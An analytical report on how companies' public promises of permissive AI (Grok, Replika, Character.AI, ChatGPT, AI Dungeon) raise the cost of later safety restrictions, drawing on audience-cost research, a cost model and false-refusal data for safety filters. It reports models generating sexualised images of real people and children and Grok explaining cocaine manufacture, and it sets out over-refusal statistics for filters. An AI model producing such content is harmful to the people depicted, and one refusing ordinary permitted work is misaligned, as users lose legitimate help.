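# Public promises of permissive AI and the cost of later safety changes

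## Promises of a permissive model and the safety changes that follow

Companies that run AI chatbots decide which requests their models will answer, and they can change those rules overnight for every user. Some have won customers by advertising that their model declines less than its rivals do. For example, when Elon Musk's company xAI launched its chatbot, Grok, its notice *Announcing Grok* (2023) offered answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Two years later people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, and xAI began to restrict it. Novak's *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 some subscribers were complaining to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, that Grok censored them.

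A *permissive promise* is a public statement, advertisement or named feature that tells people a model will allow what rival models refuse. *Tightening* is any later change that makes a model or service refuse, block or withhold more than before. Tightening may be more expensive, slower or weaker for a company that has made a permissive promise. *Reversal cost* is the added expense, delay or weakness caused by that promise.

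### Four products

Luka's Replika is a companion app in which each user talks with a single lasting character, who is a romantic partner for roughly half of users. According to De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), the paid subscription included erotic role-play. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* examines what happened when Luka removed the feature.

Grok is a general-purpose chatbot available inside Musk's social network X. After the launch notice, xAI went further and offered permissiveness as a named feature, the "Spicy" mode of its image and video tool. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) described this mode as a paid extra that became free to all users on 7 August 2025.

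Character.AI lets people invent characters and talk with them at any length. Its promise was largely an *implied promise*, an expectation of freedom based on how a product has behaved rather than on any explicit statement.

ChatGPT, OpenAI's general assistant, has declined to write erotica. In October 2025, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write it for verified adults, to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*).

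### How firmly a promise binds

A founder's slogan is the least binding kind of promise. Altman's phrase about adults doesn't specify any request that ChatGPT will answer, so OpenAI could honour it in many ways. Musk's warning that training an AI to be "woke" means training it to lie commits xAI to even less. OpenAI's specific offer of erotica, with a launch date, was more binding than the principle behind it.

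Advertisements reach people who are deciding whether to buy, and those people can keep copies. Replika's users saved screenshots of advertisements for flirting and role-play and produced them as proof, according to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*. The exact wording matters too. xAI's launch notice is remembered for the word "spicy", but the company also wrote in it that it wanted to empower users "subject to the law" and would work on safeguards against catastrophic misuse. A later block on unlawful images does not contradict the notice, though a customer who read only the headline sentence may still feel cheated.

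A promise is harder to back out of when it names a paid feature, because customers have paid for something specific and everyone can see when it disappears. Replika's subscribers paid $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, so a lifetime customer who bought the app for its erotic role-play had paid years in advance for a feature that Luka then removed.

A written policy, such as a published list of what a model may produce, is the most precise form of promise. Staff apply it and outsiders can check the model against it, although companies usually reserve the right to amend it. It counts as a promise only if the public can read it. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, recalls internal Meta guidelines, obtained by Reuters, that appeared to let the company's chatbot hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta called the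 examples inaccurate and said it had removed them. Because the guidelines were internal, no customer had signed up because of them.

An implied promise is hard to place on this scale. It has no explicit wording, yet it may matter more to users than any slogan because they have arranged part of their lives around it. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, traced romantic use of Replika back to around 2018. She said the company considered limiting it then but held off after users said such conversations helped with loneliness and sadness. By 2023 some customers had learned what to expect from Replika through years of use. Users can therefore feel that a promise is firm even where a court would not recognise it.

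### Politics, sex and dangerous help

The word "uncensored" covers at least three freedoms that have little to do with one another.

Freedom on political opinion concerns whether a model will criticise a government or argue a contested position. Refusals can be common even when no one's physical safety is at issue. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models from six providers. On average, they refused 34% of politically critical requests involving countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for countries with stronger protections, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*. A company could remove all of these refusals and still prevent its model from generating nude images.

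Permissiveness about sexual content also means different things for written erotica for adults, which is lawful in many places, and for sexual images of children or of real people who have not consented. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that xAI's successor company told the Associated Press in November 2026 that such images have no place in Grok.

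Dangerous help includes instructions for making weapons or drugs, or for breaking into computers. Musk once shared a screenshot of Grok explaining how to manufacture cocaine, and noted that the same information was already on the public web. That defence weakens as models become able to give dangerous help that a search engine cannot.

Sellers have a reason not to separate the three, since a single adjective that suggests rebellion appeals to several groups of buyers. This causes trouble when a company tightens its restrictions. In *Revert Grok's censorship*, an undated Change.org petition with about twenty recent signatures visible, a customer recalls paying for a platform where people could "freely express themselves without undue censorship" and treats the new moderation as a breach of principle. So few signatures can't establish what Grok's customers think in general, but the complaint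 shows how a buyer can hear a promise about all expression where the company might say it had offered something narrower. Someone who came for blunt political talk may then see a restriction on digitally undressing strangers in photographs as the first step in a retreat from that promise.

### What tightening involves

A company can make a model already in use more restrictive without retraining it. It can rewrite the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. It can also add a *classifier filter*, a separate model that blocks requests or answers it classifies as harmful. Both tools sometimes cause a *false refusal*, which occurs when a harmless request is blocked or declined. Some Replika users reported this in 2023, when the new filter interrupted conversations that were not erotic.

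Other methods restrict people instead of topics. *Age assurance* means estimating or checking whether a user is an adult. *Grandfathering* lets existing customers keep the old behaviour while new customers get the restricted version. A company can also put a risky feature behind a paywall, as xAI did with Grok's image tools on 9 January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the reasoning was that a subscriber with a credit card on file is easier to identify, but experts, regulators and victims said the paywall did not solve the problem.

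### The kinds of cost

Lost customers and refunds are the easiest costs for a company to count. De Freitas and colleagues expect users to value a companion app less after an unwelcome update, and they compare the effect to the reception of New Coke, the reformulated drink that Coca-Cola's customers rejected in 1985. The comparison suggests that promises may not matter much, since those customers were angry even though Coca-Cola had made no comparable promise.

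Users' anger and distress can outweigh the financial cost. After the update, Replika's characters responded to sexual advances with "let's change the subject", and moderators of a Reddit forum for users posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to *identity discontinuity*, a user's sense that the AI companion is no longer the same individual after an update. They predict the same effect from any change that damages the relationship, such as a colder tone. On this account, users react mainly because they are attached to the companion, and an advertisement matters mainly because it helped to form that attachment.

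Permissive advertising can support two kinds of legal claim. A customer may argue that the restricted product is not the one he paid for, which is a reversal cost in the strict sense. Victims and governments may use the same advertising to argue that the company intended the harm. In January 2026, thirty-five attorneys general wrote to xAI that it had marketed permissiveness as a selling point and that the making of non-consensual images looked like "a feature, not a bug" (Michigan Attorney General, *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI*, 2026; Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI*, 2026). When Virginia sued in November, its attorney general quoted the "spicy questions" line from 2023 and asked for $2,500 for each wilful violation of the state's consumer law. Because he could have quoted that line even if xAI had never restricted anything,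 the suit is a cost of having made the promise, and it gives the company a reason to tighten sooner.

Quarrels with allies arise when other people have relied on the promise. In political science, an *audience cost* is the penalty that onlookers impose on someone who commits publicly and then backs down. *Stakeholder lock-in* occurs when investors, partners, staff, allies or customers have built plans on a promise and resist its withdrawal. Party politics may sharpen such quarrels. The January letter to xAI was bipartisan, but *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) identifies the two attorneys general who sued in November, those of Virginia and Oregon, as Democrats. Their party affiliation makes it easier for Musk's supporters to see any concession as a surrender to opponents.

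A company's own staff, advisers and investors can also press it to drop a permissive promise. OpenAI delayed its promised erotic "adult mode" twice and shelved it in March 2026 after objections from all three groups, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

Finally, people outside the company continue to be harmed when it delays or does too little. Lawfare contrasts xAI's paywall with Google's response when its Gemini model generated images of Black and Asian Nazis, which were embarrassing but legal. Google switched off the image tool until it had a fix, whereas xAI began charging for its tool even though some of the images were criminal. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes were still on the service. The contrast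 between the companies is suggestive, but they differ in size, ownership and appetite for risk as well as in their advertising, and any of these differences might explain why Google moved faster.

### The cases side by side

| Product | Promise | Harm or pressure | Restriction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | By early 2023: erotic role-play as a subscription feature | 3 February 2023: Italy's data protection authority orders a halt to processing Italians' data, citing minors' access to sexual content | February 2023: Luka removes erotic role-play worldwide. 24 March: it offers the old version to users from before 1 February | De Freitas and colleagues |
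| Grok | November 2023: "spicy questions". August 2025: "Spicy" mode free to all | January 2026: attorneys general cite about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one 24-hour period | 9 January 2026: xAI limits image generation to paying subscribers | xAI; Consumer Federation of America; Illinois Attorney General; Fortune |
| Character.AI | Implied by open-ended chat | By October 2025: several lawsuits over harm to minors, at least one connected to a suicide, and an FTC inquiry | 29 October 2025: the company announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, with age assurance | Nolan |
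| ChatGPT | October 2025: erotica for verified adults | By March 2026: objections from staff, advisers and investors to a feature not yet launched | March 2026: OpenAI shelves the feature | The Next Web |

Unlike the other models, ChatGPT became no more restrictive when OpenAI withdrew its promise of erotica for adults, because the feature was shelved before anyone had used it. OpenAI said it first wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment, Android Authority reported. Six months later, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the plan still had no launch date. OpenAI did tighten ChatGPT in August 2026 for users it identifies as 13 to 17, with stricter limits on subjects such as self-harm, violence and explicit sexual content, as Elgan (2026) describes in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*. That change did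 not break Altman's promise, which covered only adults.

It is unclear in each of these cases whether the promise made the backlash worse or whether any restriction would have provoked as much. Nobody can know how users would have reacted in February 2023 if Replika had never advertised flirtation, so the answer has to come from comparing cases. Some of the available comparisons weaken the theory that the promise mattered, because they suggest that people who pay for a service dislike getting less of it regardless of what was promised. In November 2026, users of xAI's Grok Bot cried "rug pull" over cuts to how much they could use it, according to TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026). Musk blamed the cuts on running costs, and no safety rule was involved. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* reports that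 ChatGPT users called new limits on that product the "end of an era", though ChatGPT had no comparable reputation for rebellion. Many of the complaints about Grok that the FTC released to Novak concern throttling and the difficulty of cancelling, and FedScoop found throttling and missing customer support among the FTC's complaints about AI chatbots in general.

Showing that the promise had a separate effect would require different evidence. Customers would cite the promise itself when they leave or sue, or they would react more strongly than customers of a rival that imposed a similar restriction without having promised anything. Inside the company, staff would have delayed or softened a safety change because of what the company had told the public. Even then, one difficulty would remain, because a permissive promise affects who becomes a customer. If an advertisement for erotic role-play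 attracts the people who want it most, they will be the angriest when the company removes it, even if they have forgotten the advertisement.

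## Why breaking a public promise costs more than never making it

Research on broken public commitments deals mostly with governments, and much of it began with military threats. Threats are easy to make, so an opponent has little reason to believe them. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) argued that leaders can make a threat believable by issuing it in front of their own citizens, who will punish them if they back down, a penalty called the audience cost. An AI company that advertises an unfiltered model also commits itself publicly, although it usually wants to attract its audience rather than frighten a rival.

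### Audience costs

Fearon models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each side's leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The audience cost of backing down rises for as long as the public confrontation lasts. In the model, once the crisis has begun, observable military strength does not directly affect who backs down, and the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to do so.

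Audience costs are separate from what a leader loses by conceding the issue itself, which is the same however late the leader concedes. Likewise, the damage an AI company suffers for reversing a promise is separate from the ordinary expense of adding a filter. If that damage grows as audience costs do in Fearon's model, a chief executive who repeats a promise while critics attack it makes a later reversal more damaging. In the model, war can follow when both sides commit themselves before either learns how determined the other is. Officials have audiences too, so a public quarrel between a defiant company and an attorney general could end in court for the same reason.

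In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) later distinguished *tying hands* from *sinking costs*. Leaders tie their hands when they commit to something and will face consequences only if they fail to follow through. They sink costs when they spend money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops. A company ties its hands when it advertises an uncensored chatbot. The money a company spends on building a permissive image tool is a sunk cost, gone whether or not the company later restricts the tool, so it should not affect that decision.

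Survey experiments provide the most direct evidence that people punish broken commitments. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports one that comes close to the AI case, because it tested promises not to act, and a permissive promise is a promise not to block things. The 2,226 participants, recruited online, read about a foreign country invading its neighbour, in versions that varied what the US president said and did. When the president promised to stay out and did so, 51% approved. When the president threatened to send forces and then did not, only 29% approved, though US forces stayed out in both cases. Breaking a promise to stay out lowered approval less, to 41%, compared with 53% when the president had threatened to send forces and then sent them.

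The penalty was therefore 12 percentage points for breaking a promise of restraint and 22 for making an empty threat. Levy and colleagues suggest that respondents may have understood "stay out" to mean "for now", whereas the threat came with a specific trigger. That would fit the view that a slogan binds a company less than a paid feature does. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, likewise found that presidents can change the size of the penalty through their choice of words. The percentages are a poor guide to AI companies, since people judging an imaginary president don't have a subscription they can cancel or a companion they might lose.

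### Moral promises and practical ones

The reason a company gives for its promise may also matter. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, proposed that audiences treat a moral stand as a stronger commitment than a practical one and so judge its reversal more harshly. They ran 15 studies with nearly 6,000 participants. Fradera (2018), in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, describes one in which nearly 800 people read about a member of the US Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Some read a moral justification ("it's a matter of justice") and others read a practical one about the expense of changing government systems. All then learned that the politician had switched sides.

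Participants thought the politicians who had started from a moral argument were more hypocritical, and therefore less effective and less worthy of support. The researchers had considered that audiences might admire a courageous change of mind, according to the University of Utah, but participants did not find these politicians any braver. Even people who agreed with the new position saw the change as hypocritical. The effect was modest and not significant in some of the 15 studies, but the pooled data supported it. The effect also appeared in business scenarios, including one about leaders deciding whether to use sex to sell their products.

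Musk's warning about "woke" AI and Altman's phrase about adults are both moral arguments. Luka's advertisements for Replika offered flirting without appealing to any principle. The evidence from Kreps and colleagues suggests that a reversal would hurt xAI and OpenAI more than it hurt Luka, so the anger of Replika's users in 2023 probably had causes other than a broken moral promise.

People may not always judge a broken commitment more harshly than one that was never made. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) compared speakers who said it is never okay to lie with speakers who said it sometimes is. Both then told equivalent lies. Across six studies with 3,545 participants, people penalised the flexible speakers more, even though their conduct matched their words. Participants took the absolute statement as a sign of future honesty despite the lie. These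 studies did not cover content rules, but if people judge AI companies the same way, a company gains little by advertising "few restrictions, with sensible exceptions" and has a reason to promise more freedom than it can deliver.

The absolute speakers in these experiments failed to live up to their principle but never renounced it, whereas the politicians studied by Kreps and colleagues announced that they had changed their minds. A company hoping to avoid the heavier penalty might therefore keep praising free expression while quietly adding filters.

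Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that experiments on changes of mind leave out the details people normally use to tell a sincere change from pandering. An AI company's customers often have such details, and may know, for instance, whether a new rule followed a lawsuit or a study of harm. In one of their experiments, Kreps and colleagues did supply such a detail, telling participants that a transformative event, such as spending time with a death row inmate, had changed the leader's mind. Participants still saw hypocrisy but also rated the leader as more courageous.

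### Losses against a reference point

People may also resent a restriction because they experience it as a loss. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not by the final amount. They asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then choosing between a guaranteed 500 more and a 50% chance of 1,000 more. In this group, 84% chose the guaranteed 500. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a guaranteed loss of 500 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. The possible final sums were the same for both groups, but 69% of the second group gambled. In 1992 Kahneman and Tversky estimated that a typical person weighs a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain.

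By that reasoning, a company that grants a freedom and later withdraws it leaves its customers less content than if it had never granted it. This can happen without any promise, because the reference point is usually what people already have. But Kahneman and Tversky noted that it can also be an expectation, which a promise can create. Someone who subscribed to ChatGPT in late 2025 expecting the erotica Altman had announced could feel deprived of it the following March, even though the feature had never existed. Many Replika users had already had years of romantic conversations, so the advertisements probably added less to their expectations.

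### Who answers the advertisement

A promise of freedom also changes who the customers are. In *Neutral vs Conservative*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2017) argues that a community founded to escape witch-hunts will consist of "approximately three principled civil libertarians and seven zillion witches". His example is Voat, a website founded by users angry that the discussion site Reddit had banned some users and restricted offensive topics. Voat promised to welcome everyone regardless of opinion. It attracted a small percentage of ordinary Reddit users, who came out of curiosity or principle, and nearly everyone Reddit had wanted to be rid of. The result was nothing like the older Reddit, even though the rules were similar.

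This can happen even when few people want what the rules forbid. Suppose a mainstream service has a million users, 20,000 of whom want forbidden material (the figures here are invented). A rival promises to have no rules and attracts 1% of the ordinary users and 90% of the others. It gets 9,800 ordinary users and 18,000 who want the forbidden material. That second group is about 65% of the rival's users, compared with 2% of the mainstream service's original users.

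For an AI company, such a shift increases harm because more of its customers want what rivals refuse to provide. Tightening the rules later also loses the company more business, because those customers have the least reason to stay. It is uncertain how far the example applies to AI companies, partly because Alexander tells an anecdote and gives no counts. Voat's users also had to read one another's posts, so the worst of them could drive the others away, whereas Replika's customers each talk to a companion in private. Grok is closer to Voat because people share its images on X. But X also gave Grok a large audience that wasn't looking for an uncensored chatbot, which should weaken the effect.

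Without the promise, the company would never have had these customers' money. The reversal cost therefore measures what a company stands to lose when it tightens its safety rules. It doesn't measure whether the promise was worth making overall, because a company could profit from a promise for years and still find it expensive to end.

### A model of when a company tightens

A small model shows how these costs affect timing. Let *H* be the yearly harm that a permissive product causes, in dollars, and let *s* be the share of that harm that the company itself bears through fines, damages and lost business. Let *K* be the yearly cost of tightening for a company that never made a promise. Assume that tightening would end the harm completely. A company that cares only about its own costs tightens when

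*sH* > *K*.

A company that has made a permissive promise must also pay the reversal cost, *A*, so it tightens only when

*sH* > *K* + *A*.

Dividing by *s* gives the level of harm at which each company acts: *K*/*s* without the promise and (*K* + *A*)/*s* with it. All the figures in the table are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| Situation | *s* | *K* | *A* | Harm at which the company tightens |
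|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Promise | 0.5 | 10 | 25 | 70 |
| Promise that also increases liability | 0.8 | 10 | 25 | about 44 |
| Weaker promise that also increases liability | 0.8 | 10 | 5 | about 19 |

When the company bears half the harm, the promise raises the threshold for tightening from $20m to $70m of harm a year. If the harm is $60m a year, the company bears $30m of it and tightening would cost it $35m, so it waits while other people bear the remaining $30m. Without the promise, it would have tightened once the harm passed $20m.

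The promise can also raise *s*, because victims and governments can use it in court as evidence that the company invited the harm. At *s* = 0.8, the threshold falls to about $44m, still more than twice the $20m it would be without a promise. It would return to $20m only if *s* reached 1.75, with the company paying far more than the harm, as it might if courts awarded punitive damages.

A smaller reversal cost can have the opposite effect. If the promise raises *s* from 0.5 to 0.8, it makes the company tighten sooner than it otherwise would whenever *A* is below the break-even value of $6m. Whether the promise delays or speeds up tightening depends on whether it adds more to the cost of retreat or to the company's liability, which the model doesn't determine.

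A promise may also increase *H* through self-selection. If it doubles the harm, the company reaches the $44m threshold when an otherwise identical company without a promise would be causing $22m. The two companies tighten at nearly the same time, but the one that made the promise is causing twice as much harm by then.

Delay can also lead to more delay if audience costs rise during a confrontation, as Fearon assumes. If each year of public defiance adds $10m to *A* while *s* stays at 0.5, the threshold rises by $20m a year. Harm that starts below the threshold and grows by $15m a year will never reach it.

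Real decisions are more complicated. Most restrictions stop only part of the harm, and one that stopped half of it would double every threshold in the table. Executives also have to guess at *H*, and some founders may value the promise for its own sake.

### Doubts about audience costs

Some political scientists doubt that audience costs matter much outside experiments. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined international crises since 1945 and found hardly any leaders who had incurred such costs. Leaders seldom commit themselves clearly enough for anyone to show that they broke their word. They warn of unspecified "grave consequences", and when they retreat they can argue that the threat didn't cover what the opponent did. Citizens also care more about what a policy achieves than about whether it matches an earlier statement. Snyder and Borghard found no case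 in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

AI companies have less reason than governments to be vague, because a clear promise sells subscriptions. A paid plan that includes erotic role-play is harder to reinterpret than a diplomatic warning. Even so, xAI left itself a loophole, as a cautious government might, by adding "subject to the law" to its launch notice.

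The point about substance is harder to answer. A subscriber who wanted sexual images loses them whether or not anyone promised them, and a complaint about a broken promise may sound more respectable than one about lost pornography. Snyder and Borghard found audience costs in a few crises where the public was already hawkish, but they say it is difficult in such cases to separate anger at the bluff from anger at the policy. Permissive AI products attract a similar public, one that wanted the freedom before anyone promised it. In terms of the model, *K* may be large for these companies and *A* small. Tightening would still be damaging, but less of the damage would come from breaking the promise.

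The historical record could also understate audience costs. Leaders who foresee a heavy penalty for backing down will avoid making the threat, so the heaviest penalties rarely occur. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz raised this problem, and Snyder and Borghard acknowledge it. The evidence on AI companies has a similar bias. A company that would face a very heavy penalty for tightening its safety rules may never tighten them, so a comparison of companies that did will tend to include those facing lighter penalties.

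Another objection is that leaders can escape the penalty by explaining themselves. In a 2012 experiment by the political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, 39% approved of a president who backed down from a threat and cited new information, while 33% approved of one who had never become involved, though the difference was not statistically significant. Levy and colleagues found a larger effect. Approval of a president who dropped a threat rose from 29% to 65% when the president cited new information, compared with 51% for simply staying out. Citing new information also raised approval of a president who broke a promise of restraint, from 41% to 51%, which removed almost the entire penalty but brought no reward.

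A company that tightens its rules after discovering an unexpected harm might therefore lose little goodwill. That excuse works less well if critics had predicted the harm before the launch. The experimenters also told respondents as fact that the president had received new information, whereas customers have only the company's word for it. And if the company tells customers what it learned, a plaintiff's lawyer can use the statement to help show when it knew of the harm.

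A loyal political following may not protect a company from the penalty either. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) tested whether Donald Trump's supporters would excuse him for making threats and backing down. It found that the penalty for backing down did not depend on party, and that a justification reduced it. Musk's admirers might likewise object if Grok became more restrictive, but they might also accept a good explanation.

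### The case for promises that bind

Making a promise hard to break can also protect users, because some demands for tighter restrictions are demands for censorship. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that in a game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, a driver can gain an advantage by throwing out the steering wheel, because the other driver then knows they will have to swerve. A company that has visibly made its promise hard to break may similarly persuade a government that pressing it is pointless.

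Suppose, using the model's figures, that a government threatens a company with penalties of $20m a year unless its chatbot stops criticising officials. A company that has promised nothing will comply, because complying costs it only $10m. If breaking a public promise would cost the company another $25m, it would lose $35m by complying and $20m by refusing, so it refuses. Models in the Oversight Board's tests refused more requests for political criticism when the requests concerned countries with restrictive speech laws, which suggests that government pressure is a practical concern. A binding promise also lets a journalist or historian plan work that relies on a model without fearing that its maker will give way to the next complaint.

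A promise gives less protection against a government that can ban the product, since losing a whole market may hurt the company more than breaking the promise would. Authoritarian governments may not recognise the commitment. Snyder and Borghard found that authoritarian leaders facing threats from democracies did not perceive audience costs the way the theory assumes.

More seriously, a broad promise penalises good and bad restrictions alike. The $25m that discourages a company from silencing a government's critics also discourages it from blocking sexual images of real people. A company could avoid this by promising only not to restrict political opinion, which would leave it free to restrict images. This narrower promise would be more defensible than "uncensored", but the findings of Huppert and colleagues suggest that customers might trust it less.

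## How restrictions are added to a model in use and what else they block

A company that promises permissiveness only on political opinion can still block sexual images, provided its tools can tell the two kinds of request apart. No tool does this perfectly, so every restriction also blocks some harmless requests. These mistakes add to *K*, the cost of tightening that a company would face even without a promise. They can also make a narrow restriction look like a broad retreat from permissiveness, because customers judge a new rule by which of their own requests it blocks.

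### Rewriting the system prompt

The quickest way to restrict a model in use is through the system prompt, because a company can change the model's behaviour for everyone by editing a few lines. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the prompt late on a Sunday night, two days after the update had reached all users. Users see different answers after such a change but get no notice that the prompt was edited.

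The effects of editing a prompt are hard to control. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. But an edit can also have too little effect. The Decoder reported that when xAI used prompts in July 2025 to push Grok's answers to the political right, Grok's answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

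*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how many harmless requests a model refuses when an added prompt encourages refusal. The model refused 8 of 100 harmless requests without the prompt and 39 with it. With the prompt, it also refused 86% of 400 harmless requests from a benchmark designed to provoke false refusals.

### Filtering requests and answers

A classifier filter leaves the main model unchanged. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains its filters on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The filter gives each exchange a score, and the company chooses the score at which blocking begins. Lowering that score catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

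Anthropic's 2025 filter also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, according to *Exstill* (2026). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the same company that needs less. A simple test screens every exchange, using numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer, and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The first test never blocks anything itself, so it can be set to be oversensitive. The whole system needs about a fortieth of the computation of a single strong classifier that reads everything.

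Companies can deploy a crude filter much sooner than a precise one. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost every question about biology, because it feared the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false refusals but preferred them to delaying the launch by weeks or months. Staff then spent several weeks rewriting its rules, consulting experts and retraining the filter. The version released in August intervened about 85% less often on biology, though it still stopped requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

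Anthropic passes most requests blocked on Fable 5 to a less capable model and tells the user, but it blocks some outright. The company initially hid its restriction on help with developing advanced language models. After complaints, it told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restriction visible. It also warned that users might see more false refusals while it refined its filters. Anthropic had not sold Fable 5 as uncensored, so such complaints can arise without a permissive promise.

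Users may also blame the model for a filter's decision. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 models 15 requests that any well-trained model should refuse. In that test, every refusal recorded for Anthropic's models came from a filter outside the model.

### The arithmetic of false refusals

When harmful chats are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose a hypothetical service handles 10 million chats a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful chats and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would block 9,500 harmful chats and 99,900 harmless ones each day.

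| | Chats a day | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 99,900 | 9,890,100 |

The filter blocks 109,400 chats, about 91% of them harmless. If each chat comes from a different person, about 91% of blocked users did nothing wrong. There are 999 harmless chats for every harmful one, so a filter that blocks almost all the harmful chats and only 1% of the harmless ones still blocks far more harmless chats than harmful ones. For half of the blocked chats to be harmful, the filter would have to block fewer than one in a thousand harmless chats.

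Anthropic's filters appear to make fewer mistakes on ordinary traffic than the invented filter with its 1% error rate. The 2025 version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which would be 38,000 extra refusals a day on the invented service. The 2026 version flagged 0.05% of chats, or 5,000 a day, and any harmful chats it caught are included in that figure, so the false refusals must be fewer. But these filters are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and genuine attempts to get it are probably much rarer than one chat in a thousand. If they were one in 100,000, the 2026 version could catch 95 of the day's 100 attempts and 98% of the chats it blocked would still be harmless.

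An average over all traffic also doesn't show how a filter affects people who work near a forbidden subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the first version of Anthropic's filter on chemistry questions of varying difficulty. Other researchers have tested guard models, which are classifiers that screen the traffic of other models. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) tested one called Arbiter on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

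| Safeguard | Harmless requests tested | Wrongly blocked or flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 filter | Easier chemistry questions | 1.50% | *Constitutional Classifiers* |
| Anthropic's 2025 filter | Very hard chemistry questions | 26.05% | *Constitutional Classifiers* |
| Arbiter | Prompts with alarming words | 4.80% | *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* |
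| PolyGuard-8B, one of the better guard models compared | Prompts in the TRACE benchmark | 9.11% | *TRACE* |
| A guard model | 100 harmless prompts | 26%, including the model's own refusals | *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* |

The tests used different questions, so the rates can't be used to rank the products. Some rates may also be too high, because the tests can include prompts labelled harmless that a filter could reasonably flag. *GLiGuard* (2026) found that its classifier misjudged figurative uses of "punish" and "burn it down", but also that some prompts labelled harmless asked about lethal methods or covert poisoning.

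Better models can make fewer false refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins, 76.4%, but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences.

A permissive promise can make a filter's errors more common by changing who uses the product. Suppose a filter against sexual content involving children wrongly blocks 10% of lawful adult erotica and 0.1% of everything else. On a general service with 10 million daily chats, 1% of them erotica, it wrongly blocks about 20,000 chats a day. On a permissive service of the same size where 30% of chats are erotica, the same filter enforcing the same rule wrongly blocks 307,000, about fifteen times as many.

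### AI Dungeon in 2021

AI Dungeon, a text adventure from the Utah startup Latitude, was one of the first popular products built on a large language model. Players could type any action, and the model wrote what happened next. The game launched in December 2019 and had more than a million players within six weeks. In 2020 Latitude moved it to GPT-3, a powerful new model from OpenAI. OpenAI required most customers to use its content filters but exempted Latitude. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, told Utah Business that the game's appeal was "the freedom where you can do anything" and said the company didn't intend to police players' stories.

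Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that a new OpenAI monitoring system found players generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI demanded immediate action. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude recalls that it could either quickly build its own filter or adopt OpenAI's, which would have blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude built its own and switched it on as an unannounced test on 26 April 2021.

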